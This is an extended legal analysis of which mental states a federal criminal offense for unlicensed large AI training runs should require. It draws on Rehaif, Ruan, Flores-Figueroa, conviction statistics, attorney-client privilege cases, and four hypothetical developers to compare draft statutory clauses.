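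Recklessness would matter even more for another part of the bill. Schlangen writes that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which it treats as steps toward superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, but may not learn what the model can do until it has trained and tested it. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, a developer could say it discovered the trait only when the model was finished. Under a recklessness standard, it could be guilty for starting the run despite knowing of a substantial risk that the model would have the trait.

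That standard might cover most frontier developers. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said current models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems in use today. A company that had read the sponsors' statement, or its own test results, would find it hard to argue that it saw no substantial risk in training a stronger model. It could still argue that the risk was justified, but a jury might not accept this argument because Congress had banned the trait regardless of its benefits.

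In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defend the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program, but it requires willful participation or knowing support. The Atomic Energy Act offense with a 25-year minimum also requires knowledge. The comparison therefore supports the length of the sentence better than it supports imposing it for recklessness.

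Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. According to Schlangen, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A narrower bill would need to define the term and specify the mental state required for guilt, since a laboratory that uses AI to write most of its code might not know when its work had become recursive self-improvement.

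Some state legislators use mental states to limit civil liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 by state senator Bill Cunningham, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. This test concerns the developer's attitude to the harm, not its knowledge about a license. A company could know that it was training without a license and still believe, on good evidence, that its model was safe.

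### Three clauses for the model offense

A legislature that did not want courts to guess could replace the model offense with one of three clauses. The first follows section 1960 and excludes knowledge of the licensing duty:

> "Whoever conducts a training run, knowing that it exceeds 10^26 operations and that no license under this Act covers it, shall be imprisoned for up to ten years, whether or not that person knew that this Act required a license."

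The founder would be guilty under this clause, but the laboratory with the faulty log and the research team would not. The clause is less clear about the subsidiary that relied on its parent's license. The subsidiary would say it did not know that the run was unlicensed. Prosecutors would reply that it was ignorant only of the Act's requirement that it have its own license, and that the last part of the clause makes such ignorance irrelevant. One more sentence could settle the matter: "A person who honestly believes that a license covers the run does not know that the run is unlicensed."

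The second clause requires knowledge of the duty:

> "Whoever conducts a training run without a license required by this Act, knowing that the run exceeds 10^26 operations, that no such license covers it and that this Act requires one, shall be imprisoned for up to ten years."

This is safer than replacing "knowingly" with "willfully", which could lead to another argument about whether *Bryan* or *Cheek* applies. It would acquit the founder, but also a careless executive who knew Congress had passed an AI law and never read it.

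If Congress also required that large chip customers be sent notices about licenses, it could allow jurors to infer that someone who received a notice knew about the duty to get a license. It could not require jurors to infer this, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume a mental state that the prosecution has to prove.

The third clause requires knowledge of the threshold fact but only recklessness about the license fact:

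> "Whoever conducts a training run, knowing that it exceeds 10^26 operations and knowing or consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk that no license under this Act covers it, shall be imprisoned for up to ten years if no such license covers the run. It is not a defense that the person did not know that this Act required a license."

Federal immigration law already divides a crime in much the same way. Someone who transports a foreigner within the country to help that person stay illegally is guilty if the transporter knows the foreigner is here unlawfully or acts "in reckless disregard of the fact". Prosecutors therefore need to prove only recklessness about the foreigner's legal status, a fact similar to whether a developer has a license.

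Under the third clause, the research team's guilt would depend on whether it had any warning that the agency might refuse the renewal. The clause treats the two facts differently because a company can resolve most doubts about its license with a phone call, while an honest team may still disagree about an operation count after checking it twice.

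## What happened to prosecutions after courts required more knowledge

Federal prosecutors have repeatedly warned the Supreme Court that they will lose cases if they have to prove more about what a defendant knew. The Court required this extra proof in cases of identity theft in 2009 (*Flores-Figueroa*), gun possession by people barred from having guns in 2019 (*Rehaif*) and drug prescribing by doctors in 2022 (*Ruan*). Since then, prosecutors have continued to win thousands of gun convictions a year, but several doctors have had some or all of their convictions thrown out. In identity theft cases, the main thing prosecutors lost was probably a threat that had persuaded immigrant workers to plead guilty.

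### The flood of gun appeals

When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Rehaif*, Justice Alito predicted a "flood of litigation" in his dissent. Tens of thousands of prisoners convicted under the old rule were still serving their sentences.

By December 2020, people who had pleaded guilty without hearing about the new requirement had more than 80 appeals pending in the Fourth Circuit alone, according to *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* by Wall, the acting Solicitor General. Wall was representing the government and asking the Supreme Court to reverse a Fourth Circuit ruling for a defendant named Michael Gary, so he had reason to stress the burden of these appeals. Gary's lawyers, Albro, Fisher and colleagues, replied in their *Brief in Opposition* that the problem was temporary. They said it affected only people sentenced before *Rehaif* whose first appeals were still under way, since judges were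 presumably now explaining the requirement to everyone who pleaded guilty.

Wall conceded that few of these defendants would try to convince a jury that they hadn't known they were felons. He thought they were hoping that witnesses had forgotten what happened or that prosecutors would drop an old case to avoid a trial. Much of the burden of *Rehaif* therefore came from changing the rule after thousands of convictions. Congress could avoid that burden in an AI licensing law by specifying from the start what prosecutors must prove.

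The Supreme Court's *Greer v. United States* (2021) stopped most of the appeals by people with felony convictions. A jury had convicted Gregory Greer of possessing a gun without having to decide whether he knew he was a felon. The other defendant, Gary, had pleaded guilty to the same crime. Neither man had argued in the trial court that the government had to prove he knew he was a felon, so each had to show a "reasonable probability" that the outcome would have been different under the correct rule.

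Justice Kavanaugh called this "an uphill climb" because "if a person is a felon, he ordinarily knows he is a felon." Greer had five felony convictions and had served prison sentences of 36 and 20 months. Neither Greer nor Gary had told the appeals courts that he would have offered evidence that he didn't know he was a felon. Both lost, although Justice Sotomayor would have let the Fourth Circuit reconsider Gary's case.

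Sotomayor agreed with the result for Greer but warned against reading the decision as a presumption that every felon knows his status. Prosecutors still have to prove that knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. She mentioned Jesmene Lockhart, who had spent more than six years in prison before his gun charge. An appeals judge had predicted that the government would have no difficulty proving Lockhart knew his status. At his new trial, Lockhart testified, and his only defense was that he had not known he was a felon. The jury acquitted him, as Lee recounts in *Pondering the aftermath of a landmark ruling in felon-in-possession cases*.

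Antwan Heyward also succeeded, under the same demanding test that Greer and Gary had failed. He had earlier been convicted of possessing cocaine in South Carolina. The maximum sentence was three years, so the crime counted as a felony under the gun ban, but the judge had given him a suspended one-year sentence with six months of probation. According to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Heyward* (2022), the Fourth Circuit found that he had a believable reason for not knowing that his crime was punishable by more than a year in prison.

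Alito suggested that the new requirement might even hurt some defendants. A defendant who admits to a felony conviction can normally keep the jury from hearing what the crime was. But if prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew about the conviction, Alito thought they might be able to introduce the details. A developer that denied knowing its license had lapsed could face a similar problem, because prosecutors might respond with evidence of its past disputes with the agency.

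### Gun convictions before and after 2019

The yearly figures show no lasting collapse in gun convictions. The table takes its figures from two editions of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Felon in Possession of a Firearm* and from the Commission's newer fact sheet, *18 U.S.C. § 922(g) Firearms Offenses*. Each figure is the number of federal cases with a conviction under section 922(g), the gun ban at issue in *Rehaif*.

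| Fiscal year | Section 922(g) cases | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,984 | |
| 2016 | 5,391 | +8% |
| 2017 | 6,032 | +12% |
| 2018 | 6,719 | +11% |
| 2019 | 7,647 | +14% |
| 2020 | 6,782 | −11% |
| 2021 | 7,454 | +10% |
| 2022 | 8,688 | +17% |
| 2023 | 8,039 | −7% |
| 2024 | 7,418 | −8% |
| 2025 | 7,245 | −2% |

The federal fiscal year ends in September, so 2020 was the first full year after *Rehaif*. Gun ban cases fell by 11% that year, but the pandemic also disrupted the courts from March. Between 2019 and 2021, federal cases of all kinds fell by about 25%, from 76,538 to 57,287, while gun ban cases fell by less than 3%. Gun ban cases reached their highest level in the table in 2022. In 2025 they were about 5% below their 2019 level but well above their levels from 2015 through 2018.

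These figures cannot isolate the effect of *Rehaif* because enforcement was changing at the same time. Two weeks before the decision, TRAC's *Federal Weapons Prosecutions Continue to Climb in 2019* (2019) reported that weapons prosecutions had risen 68.7% since 2014. Convictions might have risen even faster if *Rehaif* had not required prosecutors to prove more.

The decline after 2022 is just as hard to interpret. That year, in *Bruen*, the Supreme Court told judges to test gun laws against the country's historical tradition of regulation, and defendants began to argue that the gun ban itself was unconstitutional. The Trace (2024) describes judges who reluctantly dismissed charges on that ground, which has nothing to do with what the defendants knew.

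The counts also leave out acquittals, dropped charges and people prosecutors decided not to charge. A better test would compare the share of gun charges that ended in conviction before and after 2019, among defendants with similar records.

The totals are also a poor measure of what happened to people whose status is less obvious than a felony conviction. In 2025, 89% of those convicted under the gun ban were barred because of a felony. Oniel Russell, whose conviction the Eleventh Circuit vacated after *Rehaif*, was an immigrant. According to Criminal Legal News, the immigration authorities had approved an American citizen's petition to recognize him as her husband. He had a much better reason than Greer to be unsure whether the ban applied to him. If *Rehaif* made it hard to convict people like Russell, the totals would barely change.

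### Which doctors' convictions survived

After the Supreme Court sent the two doctors' cases back to the appeals courts, Shakeel Kahn won a new trial on every charge. The Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Kahn* (2023) that the faulty jury instructions had "infected" all of his convictions.

Ruan gained much less. The Eleventh Circuit vacated his and his partner John Patrick Couch's convictions for unlawfully dispensing drugs. According to Midpage's *United States v. Xiulu Ruan*, there was ample evidence that the doctors believed their prescriptions were proper, and the jury might have convicted them only because it thought a reasonable doctor would have known better. But the court upheld their convictions for drug conspiracy, health-care fraud, kickbacks and money laundering, among other crimes.

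The drug conspiracy convictions survived because the faulty instruction had not affected them, as Bloomberg Law explains in *Doctor ‘Pill Mill’ Convictions Partly Undone After SCOTUS Ruling*. To convict on conspiracy, jurors already had to find that the doctors knew the plan had an unlawful purpose. Ruan had won a unanimous judgment in the Supreme Court, but the trial judge again sentenced him to 252 months in prison and Couch to 240, according to the Justice Department's *Former Mobile Pain Management Doctors Xiulu Ruan and John Patrick Couch Resentenced*.

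Justia's *USA v. Kendrick Eugene Duldulao, et al* (2023) reports similar results for two doctors at a Florida pain clinic. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conspiracy convictions of both Duldulao and his colleague Medardo Santos but ordered a new trial on three other counts against Santos. The same court upheld all of James Heaton's convictions, including 102 counts of unlawfully dispensing drugs, according to Justia's *USA v. Dr. James Heaton* (2023). The jury had also convicted Heaton of helping people obtain drugs by deception, and a doctor who does that is unlikely to believe that the prescriptions are proper.

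Prosecutors in AI cases could likewise protect a case by adding charges that don't depend on the licensing law. If executives lied to the agency about the size of a training run, prosecutors could also charge them with making false statements, and that conviction might stand even if a court later overturned the one for unlicensed training. Prosecutors would have no such charge to add against the founder who had never heard of the Act and had deceived nobody.

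These rulings do not show how often properly instructed juries acquit doctors, or how many investigations prosecutors dropped after 2022 because they doubted they could prove what a doctor believed. *Ruan* may have discouraged hardly any prosecutions, or more than the number of convictions it overturned.

*Greer* and *Kahn* alone do not show that a doctor's knowledge is harder to prove than a felon's, because part of the difference in results comes from a rule of procedure. Ruan had asked at trial for an instruction about his knowledge, so the government had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the judge's error was harmless, whereas Greer and Gary had the burden themselves. Heyward's case is better evidence that the kind of fact matters, because he faced the same test as Greer and Gary and passed it.

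### Identity theft and the loss of a threat

Since *Flores-Figueroa*, prosecutors have often proved that a defendant knew an identity was real by showing that the defendant relied on it to pass an official check. In *United States v. Gomez-Castro* (2010), for example, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a woman who had used someone else's identity to get government documents. A jury could infer that she would not have risked applying unless she was confident the agency would find a real person in its records.

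That method works less well against someone who bought a Social Security card from a stranger and showed it only to an employer. Before 2009, prosecutors could threaten such a person with the mandatory two-year sentence regardless of what the person knew. They did this after immigration agents raided a meatpacking plant in Postville, Iowa, in May 2008, and within weeks more than 250 workers had pleaded guilty to lesser charges, most of them in return for five months in prison. *Flores-Figueroa* made that threat much weaker, because many of the workers could have said they did not know whether the numbers on their cards were real.

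Annual counts of aggravated identity theft convictions would not show this effect. The Postville workers who accepted the deal before 2009 were not convicted of that crime, and workers whom prosecutors could no longer threaten with it afterward would not be either. Convictions could even rise after such a decision if prosecutors turned to thieves who steal from bank accounts and clearly know that their victims exist.

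A broad AI offense could give prosecutors the same kind of leverage. If they did not have to prove that a laboratory's managers knew the true operation count, they could threaten the managers with ten years in prison for a miscount, then offer to let them plead guilty to a minor record-keeping offense instead. Managers who had made an honest mistake might take the offer because they would have no defense at trial. A knowledge requirement would protect them even if no case went to trial.

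### Where the three AI facts would fall

Having to prove knowledge seems to hinder prosecutors little when nearly every defendant knows the fact, as with a felony conviction. It seems to hinder them more when the fact depends on judgment, as with the proper use of opioids, or when a defendant may never have had reason to find it out, as with whether a purchased Social Security number belongs to a real person. This modest pattern rests on a few appeals and on case counts that many other things affected, and applying it to AI training is an inference.

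Lacking a license is probably similar to having a felony conviction, because a company ordinarily knows whether it has a license, and a jury would ordinarily assume so. The comparison is imperfect, since a person is more likely to remember going to prison than a company is to notice that a permit has expired. Like Heyward, the research team whose refusal letter went astray would have a specific and believable reason for its mistake. Such cases should be uncommon, so requiring proof that a developer knew it had no license would probably prevent few deserved convictions.

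How hard it is to prove that a team knew its run exceeded the limit depends largely on how far over it went. A team could hardly miss a large excess, just as a person could hardly miss their own felony conviction. Near the limit, the team's belief could depend on an estimate, and prosecutors could lose the case as they lost some of the charges against Ruan. Close cases might be more common than they first appear, because a licensing law gives developers a reason to plan runs that end just below the limit.

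Prosecutors are most likely to have trouble proving that a developer knew it needed a license, though not at every company. An executive who has lobbied Congress about the Act could hardly claim to be unaware of it. But the drug company with the protein model could honestly conclude that it needed no license, much as a doctor can honestly misjudge whether a prescription is proper. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew it needed one.

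## The same training run prosecuted under each choice

The mental-state requirement can determine who goes to prison even when the training runs are identical. Suppose four developers each run 20,000 chips for 140 days and use 1.08 × 10^26 operations, exceeding the limit in the model offense. None has a valid license. At each company the chief executive makes every decision, so the company knows only what that one person knows.

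Developer A planned to use 9.6 × 10^25 operations, but its chips did more work per hour than it expected. The developer knew that it had no license and that larger runs needed one. It learned the true total a week after the run ended.

Developer B knew the total and had obtained a three-year license, which stayed valid only if B paid a yearly fee. Its bank rejected the second payment, and the agency sent the warning to an old address. The license lapsed a month before the run began, but B thought it was still valid.

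Developer C knew the total and knew it had no license. It had read the Act and believed research runs were exempt, but the Act contains no such exemption.

Developer D knew the total, knew it had no license and knew the Act required one. It hid the run by recording it as two unrelated projects, each half the size.

The table shows the likely verdicts if the jurors correctly work out what each developer knew. In the first four rows, the absence of a license is an element of the crime. The last row uses the exception version of the statute, with the order of proof from *Ruan*.

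| What prosecutors must prove the developer knew | A (miscounted) | B (license lapsed) | C (thought research was exempt) | D (hid the run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it was training a model | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The threshold fact as well | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The license fact as well | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The licensing duty as well | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
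| License as an exception, as in *Ruan* | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |

If prosecutors need only prove that the developer knew it was training a model, A and D are guilty of the same crime, and D's deceit matters only at sentencing. A has a defense under every other rule because it did not know the size of its run. That defense would fail if A's chief executive had seen the total pass 10^26 on about day 130 and let the run continue.

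B is guilty in the second row even though it applied for a license, received one and tried to pay for it. Under the exception version, B can first produce its license certificate, which still shows an end date after the run. Prosecutors must then prove that the license had lapsed and that B knew this. The verdict is only probable, because a court might decide that a lapsed certificate is not evidence of authorization.

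D has no certificate to produce, so under the exception version prosecutors never have to prove what it knew about licenses.

### Why C is the hardest case

C's belief is no defense in the third row because C knew it had no license. Its mistake was about whether it needed one, which is a mistake of law.

The closest real case is *People v. Marrero* (1987). Police arrested Julio Marrero, a federal corrections officer, in a Manhattan social club with a loaded pistol and no permit. New York let peace officers carry guns without a permit, and Marrero believed he qualified. A trial judge dismissed the charge, but a divided appeals court reinstated it, according to Judge Bellacosa, who later wrote the decision of New York's highest court. That court held that Marrero's mistake was no defense, by a vote of four to three, according to Open Casebook's *Class 4*. Marrero had a better argument than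 C because the exemption he misread existed.

C is not guilty in the fourth row because it did not know about the licensing duty. Either the third or the fourth row could apply to the model offense, so C's legal position is much the same as that of the founder who had never heard of the Act. But jurors might find it harder to believe that someone had read the Act and still misunderstood it.

If C had thought there was a 30% chance that the Act required a license, it would still be not guilty in the fourth row, because it took a risk but did not know of the duty. If it had thought the Act very probably required one and avoided asking a lawyer so that it would not find out, a court could treat that as knowledge.

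Under the exception version, the verdict on C depends on how the exception is worded. The sample text excepts runs "authorized by a license under this Act", and C knew that it had no license. The drug law in *Ruan* has a broader exception, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted as "Except as authorized by this subchapter". If Congress wrote "Except as authorized by this Act", either a license or an exemption in the Act would count as authorization.

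Suppose the Act had that broader wording and exempted research "conducted for a university". Suppose also that C trained its model under a contract with a university that let C sell the model. The contract would be some evidence of authorization, so prosecutors would have to prove that C knew the exemption did not cover the run. The doctors in *Ruan* also disputed the limits of their authorization. But if the Act had no research exemption, C would have no evidence of authorization to produce, and it would probably be guilty even with the broader wording.

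### What each side would bring to court

Under the first four rules, prosecutors must also prove that the run was over the limit and unlicensed, whatever the developer knew. The defense does not have to present evidence, although presenting none is risky if the prosecution's case is strong.

| Rule | What prosecutors must prove about knowledge | Their likely evidence | What the defense would want to produce |
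|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | The developer knew it was training a model. | Cluster logs, chip rental contracts, testimony from the engineers who started the run | Evidence that the count is wrong or that a license covered the run |
| Threshold fact as well | It also knew the run exceeded 10^26 operations. | Run plans and budgets, progress reports, messages about the total, testimony about who read them | A plan for a smaller run and the estimate that proved wrong |
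| License fact as well | It also knew that no license covered the run. | Letters from the agency, delivery receipts, fee records, testimony from compliance staff | The license certificate, proof of payment, signs that a notice went astray |
| Licensing duty as well | It also knew that the Act required a license. | Notices about the Act, emails about avoiding the agency, legal memos if prosecutors can get them | Legal advice that the run was exempt, notes on how the developer read the Act |
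| License as an exception | It knew the run exceeded 10^26 operations and, once there is evidence of a license, that none covered the run. | The evidence for the threshold fact, then the evidence for the license fact | Some evidence of a license, which it must produce to raise the issue |

A dollar budget is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be the same for all four developers, who used the same chips for the same time. A run plan would be more useful, since A's would show an expected total of 9.6 × 10^25 and D's would show 1.08 × 10^26.

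Logs can show that a screen displayed the total, but prosecutors also need to prove that the chief executive saw it. An engineer could provide that evidence by testifying, "I told her on day 131." The defense would then ask whether prosecutors had promised not to charge the engineer in return.

### How one email can prove three facts

Requiring knowledge of more facts seems to make convictions much less likely. Suppose the evidence gives a 0.9 probability that a developer knew the threshold fact, and the same probability for the license fact and for the licensing duty. If the three are independent, the probability that it knew all of them is:

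> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

There is then about a 27% chance that the developer did not know at least one of them, which most jurors would probably consider a reasonable doubt. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) discusses this puzzle mainly for civil cases but notes that it also arises in criminal ones. It uses 0.9 only to illustrate proof beyond reasonable doubt.

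Schwartz and Sober argue that most elements of a legal claim are not independent, because evidence for one tends to support the others. The correct calculation therefore uses the probability of each fact given the ones already established:

> P(all three) = P(duty) × P(license fact, given duty) × P(threshold fact, given both)

Suppose investigators find an email from D's chief executive that reads, "Can we do 1.1 × 10^26 without applying for the license?" Someone who writes this almost certainly knows how large the run will be, that the company has no license and that it needs one. There may be a 10% chance that somebody else wrote the email from the executive's account, but that doubt applies to all three facts together. If the email makes the other two facts 99% likely once the first is established, the calculation is:

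> 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.88

The exact wording of such an email matters. A might have written, "How do we avoid having to apply for a license?" while planning a run below the limit. The email would show that A knew about the duty and had no license, but it would also support A's claim that it meant to stay under 10^26.

Sometimes the facts are close to independent, as in Schwartz and Sober's example of a person with a felony conviction who has a gun. Evidence of the gun does little to show the conviction. B is similar because knowing a run's size does not help anyone discover that a bank has rejected a payment.

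Schwartz and Sober also accept that a new element makes a case harder to prove if it requires new evidence. Knowledge of the licensing duty is such an element in C's case, because logs and agency records could show that C knew the other two facts without showing how it understood the Act.

Kevin Clermont's *Death of Paradox* quotes the more practical view that plaintiffs are less likely to win when they must prove more disputed elements. He adds that a case may have only one disputed element. A, B and C would each dispute one fact, and prosecutors would lose only if the law required them to prove that the developer knew that fact.

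### When the best evidence is a lawyer's advice

If prosecutors must prove that C knew about the licensing duty, the most important evidence may be what its lawyers told it. C could be acquitted if a memo advised that research runs were exempt, or convicted if the memo warned that they were not. If the law does not require knowledge of the duty, C is guilty even if an excellent lawyer approved the run. Wrong advice from the licensing agency might still be a defense, because courts sometimes excuse people whom an official has misled about the law.

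The jury might never see either memo, because attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court if the purpose was to get legal advice. The privilege is meant to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, which helps them obey the law. Prosecutors normally cannot make C hand over the memos, but C can give up the privilege and use them in its defense.

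The Second Circuit (2026) listed four requirements for the advice-of-counsel defense when it upheld the fraud convictions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A defendant must have told the lawyer everything relevant, asked whether the conduct was legal, received advice that it was, and relied on that advice in good faith. C would not have to prove its innocence, however. Anello and Albert (2026), in *When an Executive's Defense May Waive Company Privilege*, explain that evidence of legal advice can help a defendant by raising a reasonable doubt about intent.

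Telling the lawyer everything is often the hardest requirement to meet. Bankman-Fried wanted to testify that lawyers had arranged loans to him, but he had not told them that the money came from FTX customers. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Second Circuit agreed that it could give his conduct "a misplaced air of legality". C's memo would help C little if C had told its lawyer that the model was only for research while already planning to sell it.

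Using the memo would also expose other advice. McGuireWoods' *Privilege Implications of an Explicit or Implicit “Advice of Counsel” Defense* describes a 2017 case in which a defendant named Trotter gave up the privilege for three lawyers. Prosecutors pointed out that four others had also advised him, and the court ordered him to identify every lawyer who had advised him on the subject and give up the privilege for all of them. If one lawyer told C that it was exempt and two said it was not, C could not show the jury only the favorable memo.

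C could lose the privilege even without producing a memo. According to the National Law Review, the Second Circuit held in *Bilzerian* that a defendant's conversations with lawyers became "directly relevant" once he testified that he thought his actions were lawful. If C's chief executive testified, "I thought research runs were exempt", prosecutors could ask to see the legal advice on that point. The defense could avoid this by not having the executive testify and arguing that prosecutors had not proved knowledge, but jurors would then not hear C's explanation from the person who made the decision.

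Statements made long before a trial can also waive attorney-client privilege. In *United States v. Simpson*, the defendants had repeatedly told customers that their lawyers had reviewed the business and found it legal, and the court held that the defendants had lost the privilege for that advice. A developer that tells investors "our lawyers say this run is exempt" takes the same risk.

Some defendants try to mention that lawyers were involved without revealing what the lawyers said. Courts disagree about how far to allow this. Anello and Albert cite a 2004 decision, *Howard v. SEC*, in which a federal appeals court let an executive rely on lawyers' involvement without meeting every formal requirement. In Bankman-Fried's case, the judge first made him testify about lawyers without the jury present, and prosecutors cross-examined him. He could then tell the jury about lawyers' involvement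 on only one of four subjects. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal* points out that the earlier questioning gave prosecutors more material to use against him when he testified before the jury.

### Whose privilege is it?

At a larger company, the defendant may not be able to use the memo at all, because the privilege belongs to the company, which may not want to give it up. This happened to Aditya Humad, the chief financial officer of the spinal device maker SpineFrontier. Prosecutors accused the company and two executives of paying surgeons bribes disguised as consulting fees. A law firm had written letters approving the consulting agreements on the assumption that the payments would not depend on how much business the surgeons brought in, but prosecutors said they did.

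After prosecutors dropped the charges against SpineFrontier, Humad wanted to use the law firm's involvement as evidence of his good faith, but the company wanted to protect its privilege. The trial judge ruled that Humad's defense would waive the privilege for his communications with the firm. In *United States of America v. SpineFrontier, Inc* (2025), the First Circuit set aside that ruling and told the judge to reconsider whether Humad alone could waive the company's privilege.

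Judge Rikelman wrote that Humad could mention that the company had hired a law firm without affecting the company's attorney-client privilege. But if he suggested that the lawyers had approved what he actually did, prosecutors might be entitled to see what he had told the lawyers. She did not decide whether a defendant's constitutional right to present a defense can override a company's privilege. Few reported cases address this conflict, and those that do suggest that courts should balance the two interests, according to *A Primer on the Collisions Between Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege and Executives* (Shepard, Lang and Kotlarsky, 2022).

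Suppose C were a large company and its research director started the run because the general counsel said it was exempt. The company might refuse to release that advice for fear of lawsuits. The director would then have a strong defense but no obvious way to prove it. A law that requires knowledge of the duty could let a court examine such advice privately and admit only the parts about licensing.

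Privilege would give D less protection, because it does not cover requests for a lawyer's help in committing a crime. If D asked its lawyer how to disguise the run from the agency, prosecutors could probably obtain the exchange. But if a developer asked in good faith whether it needed a license, was told it did and went ahead anyway, the advice would probably stay privileged, so prosecutors might never see the best evidence that the developer knew the law.

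Asking a chatbot is riskier than asking a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, the defendant had created about 31 documents recording the exchanges, which the FBI later seized, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). If C's chief executive had asked a chatbot whether research runs needed a license, prosecutors could probably read the question and the answer. An answer that there was no research exemption would be strong evidence against C, though the executive might claim not to have believed it.

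### Honest mistakes and careless developers

None of the five rules separates careful developers from careless ones. Suppose ten developers miscount as A did, and seven of them checked their estimates properly but three did not. A rule that requires only knowledge of the training would convict all ten, while one that requires knowledge of the threshold fact would acquit all ten unless any of the three careless developers suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

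Congress could write a negligence standard to convict only the careless three, but after *Ruan* courts are unlikely to create one themselves.

The broadest rule would give A a strong reason to leave a margin for error. A's run used 12.5% more operations than planned, so planning for 8.8 × 10^25 would have kept it legal. But developers who leave a margin give up some training that the law allows. Legislators who think large models are dangerous might welcome a wider margin, but they could also get one by lowering the threshold.

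If the law requires knowledge of the threshold fact but not the license fact, A is not guilty and B is, because B could have checked its license with one phone call. But B had already convinced the agency that it should have a license, so sending its chief executive to prison would do little to protect the public from dangerous models. Requiring knowledge of the license fact would protect B, and also developers that never bother to check whether their licenses are still valid.

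Requiring prosecutors to also prove that the developer knew it needed a license would protect C, but it would make it easier for D to lie. If D had left no revealing emails, its chief executive could claim to have thought that research was exempt. D's false project records would make that claim hard to believe, although D might say it falsified them to hide the run from competitors. Without this requirement, D could not use that defense, but C would face up to ten years in prison for misreading a statute. The threat of prison would not have deterred C directly, because C did not think it was breaking the law, but it might have persuaded C to ask the agency first.

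Under the exception version, a developer's record-keeping matters more. If B had lost its certificate and every email about it, it might be unable to produce any evidence of a license, even though its belief was just as honest. The agency could reduce that risk by giving the defense a copy of any license it had ever issued to the developer.

If Congress also lets the agency impose civil penalties, as in export law, the agency could still penalize a careless developer who is acquitted. But a fine that would deter a small laboratory may do little to deter a company that has just spent $134 million on a training run, and some legislators would want its executives to worry about prison.
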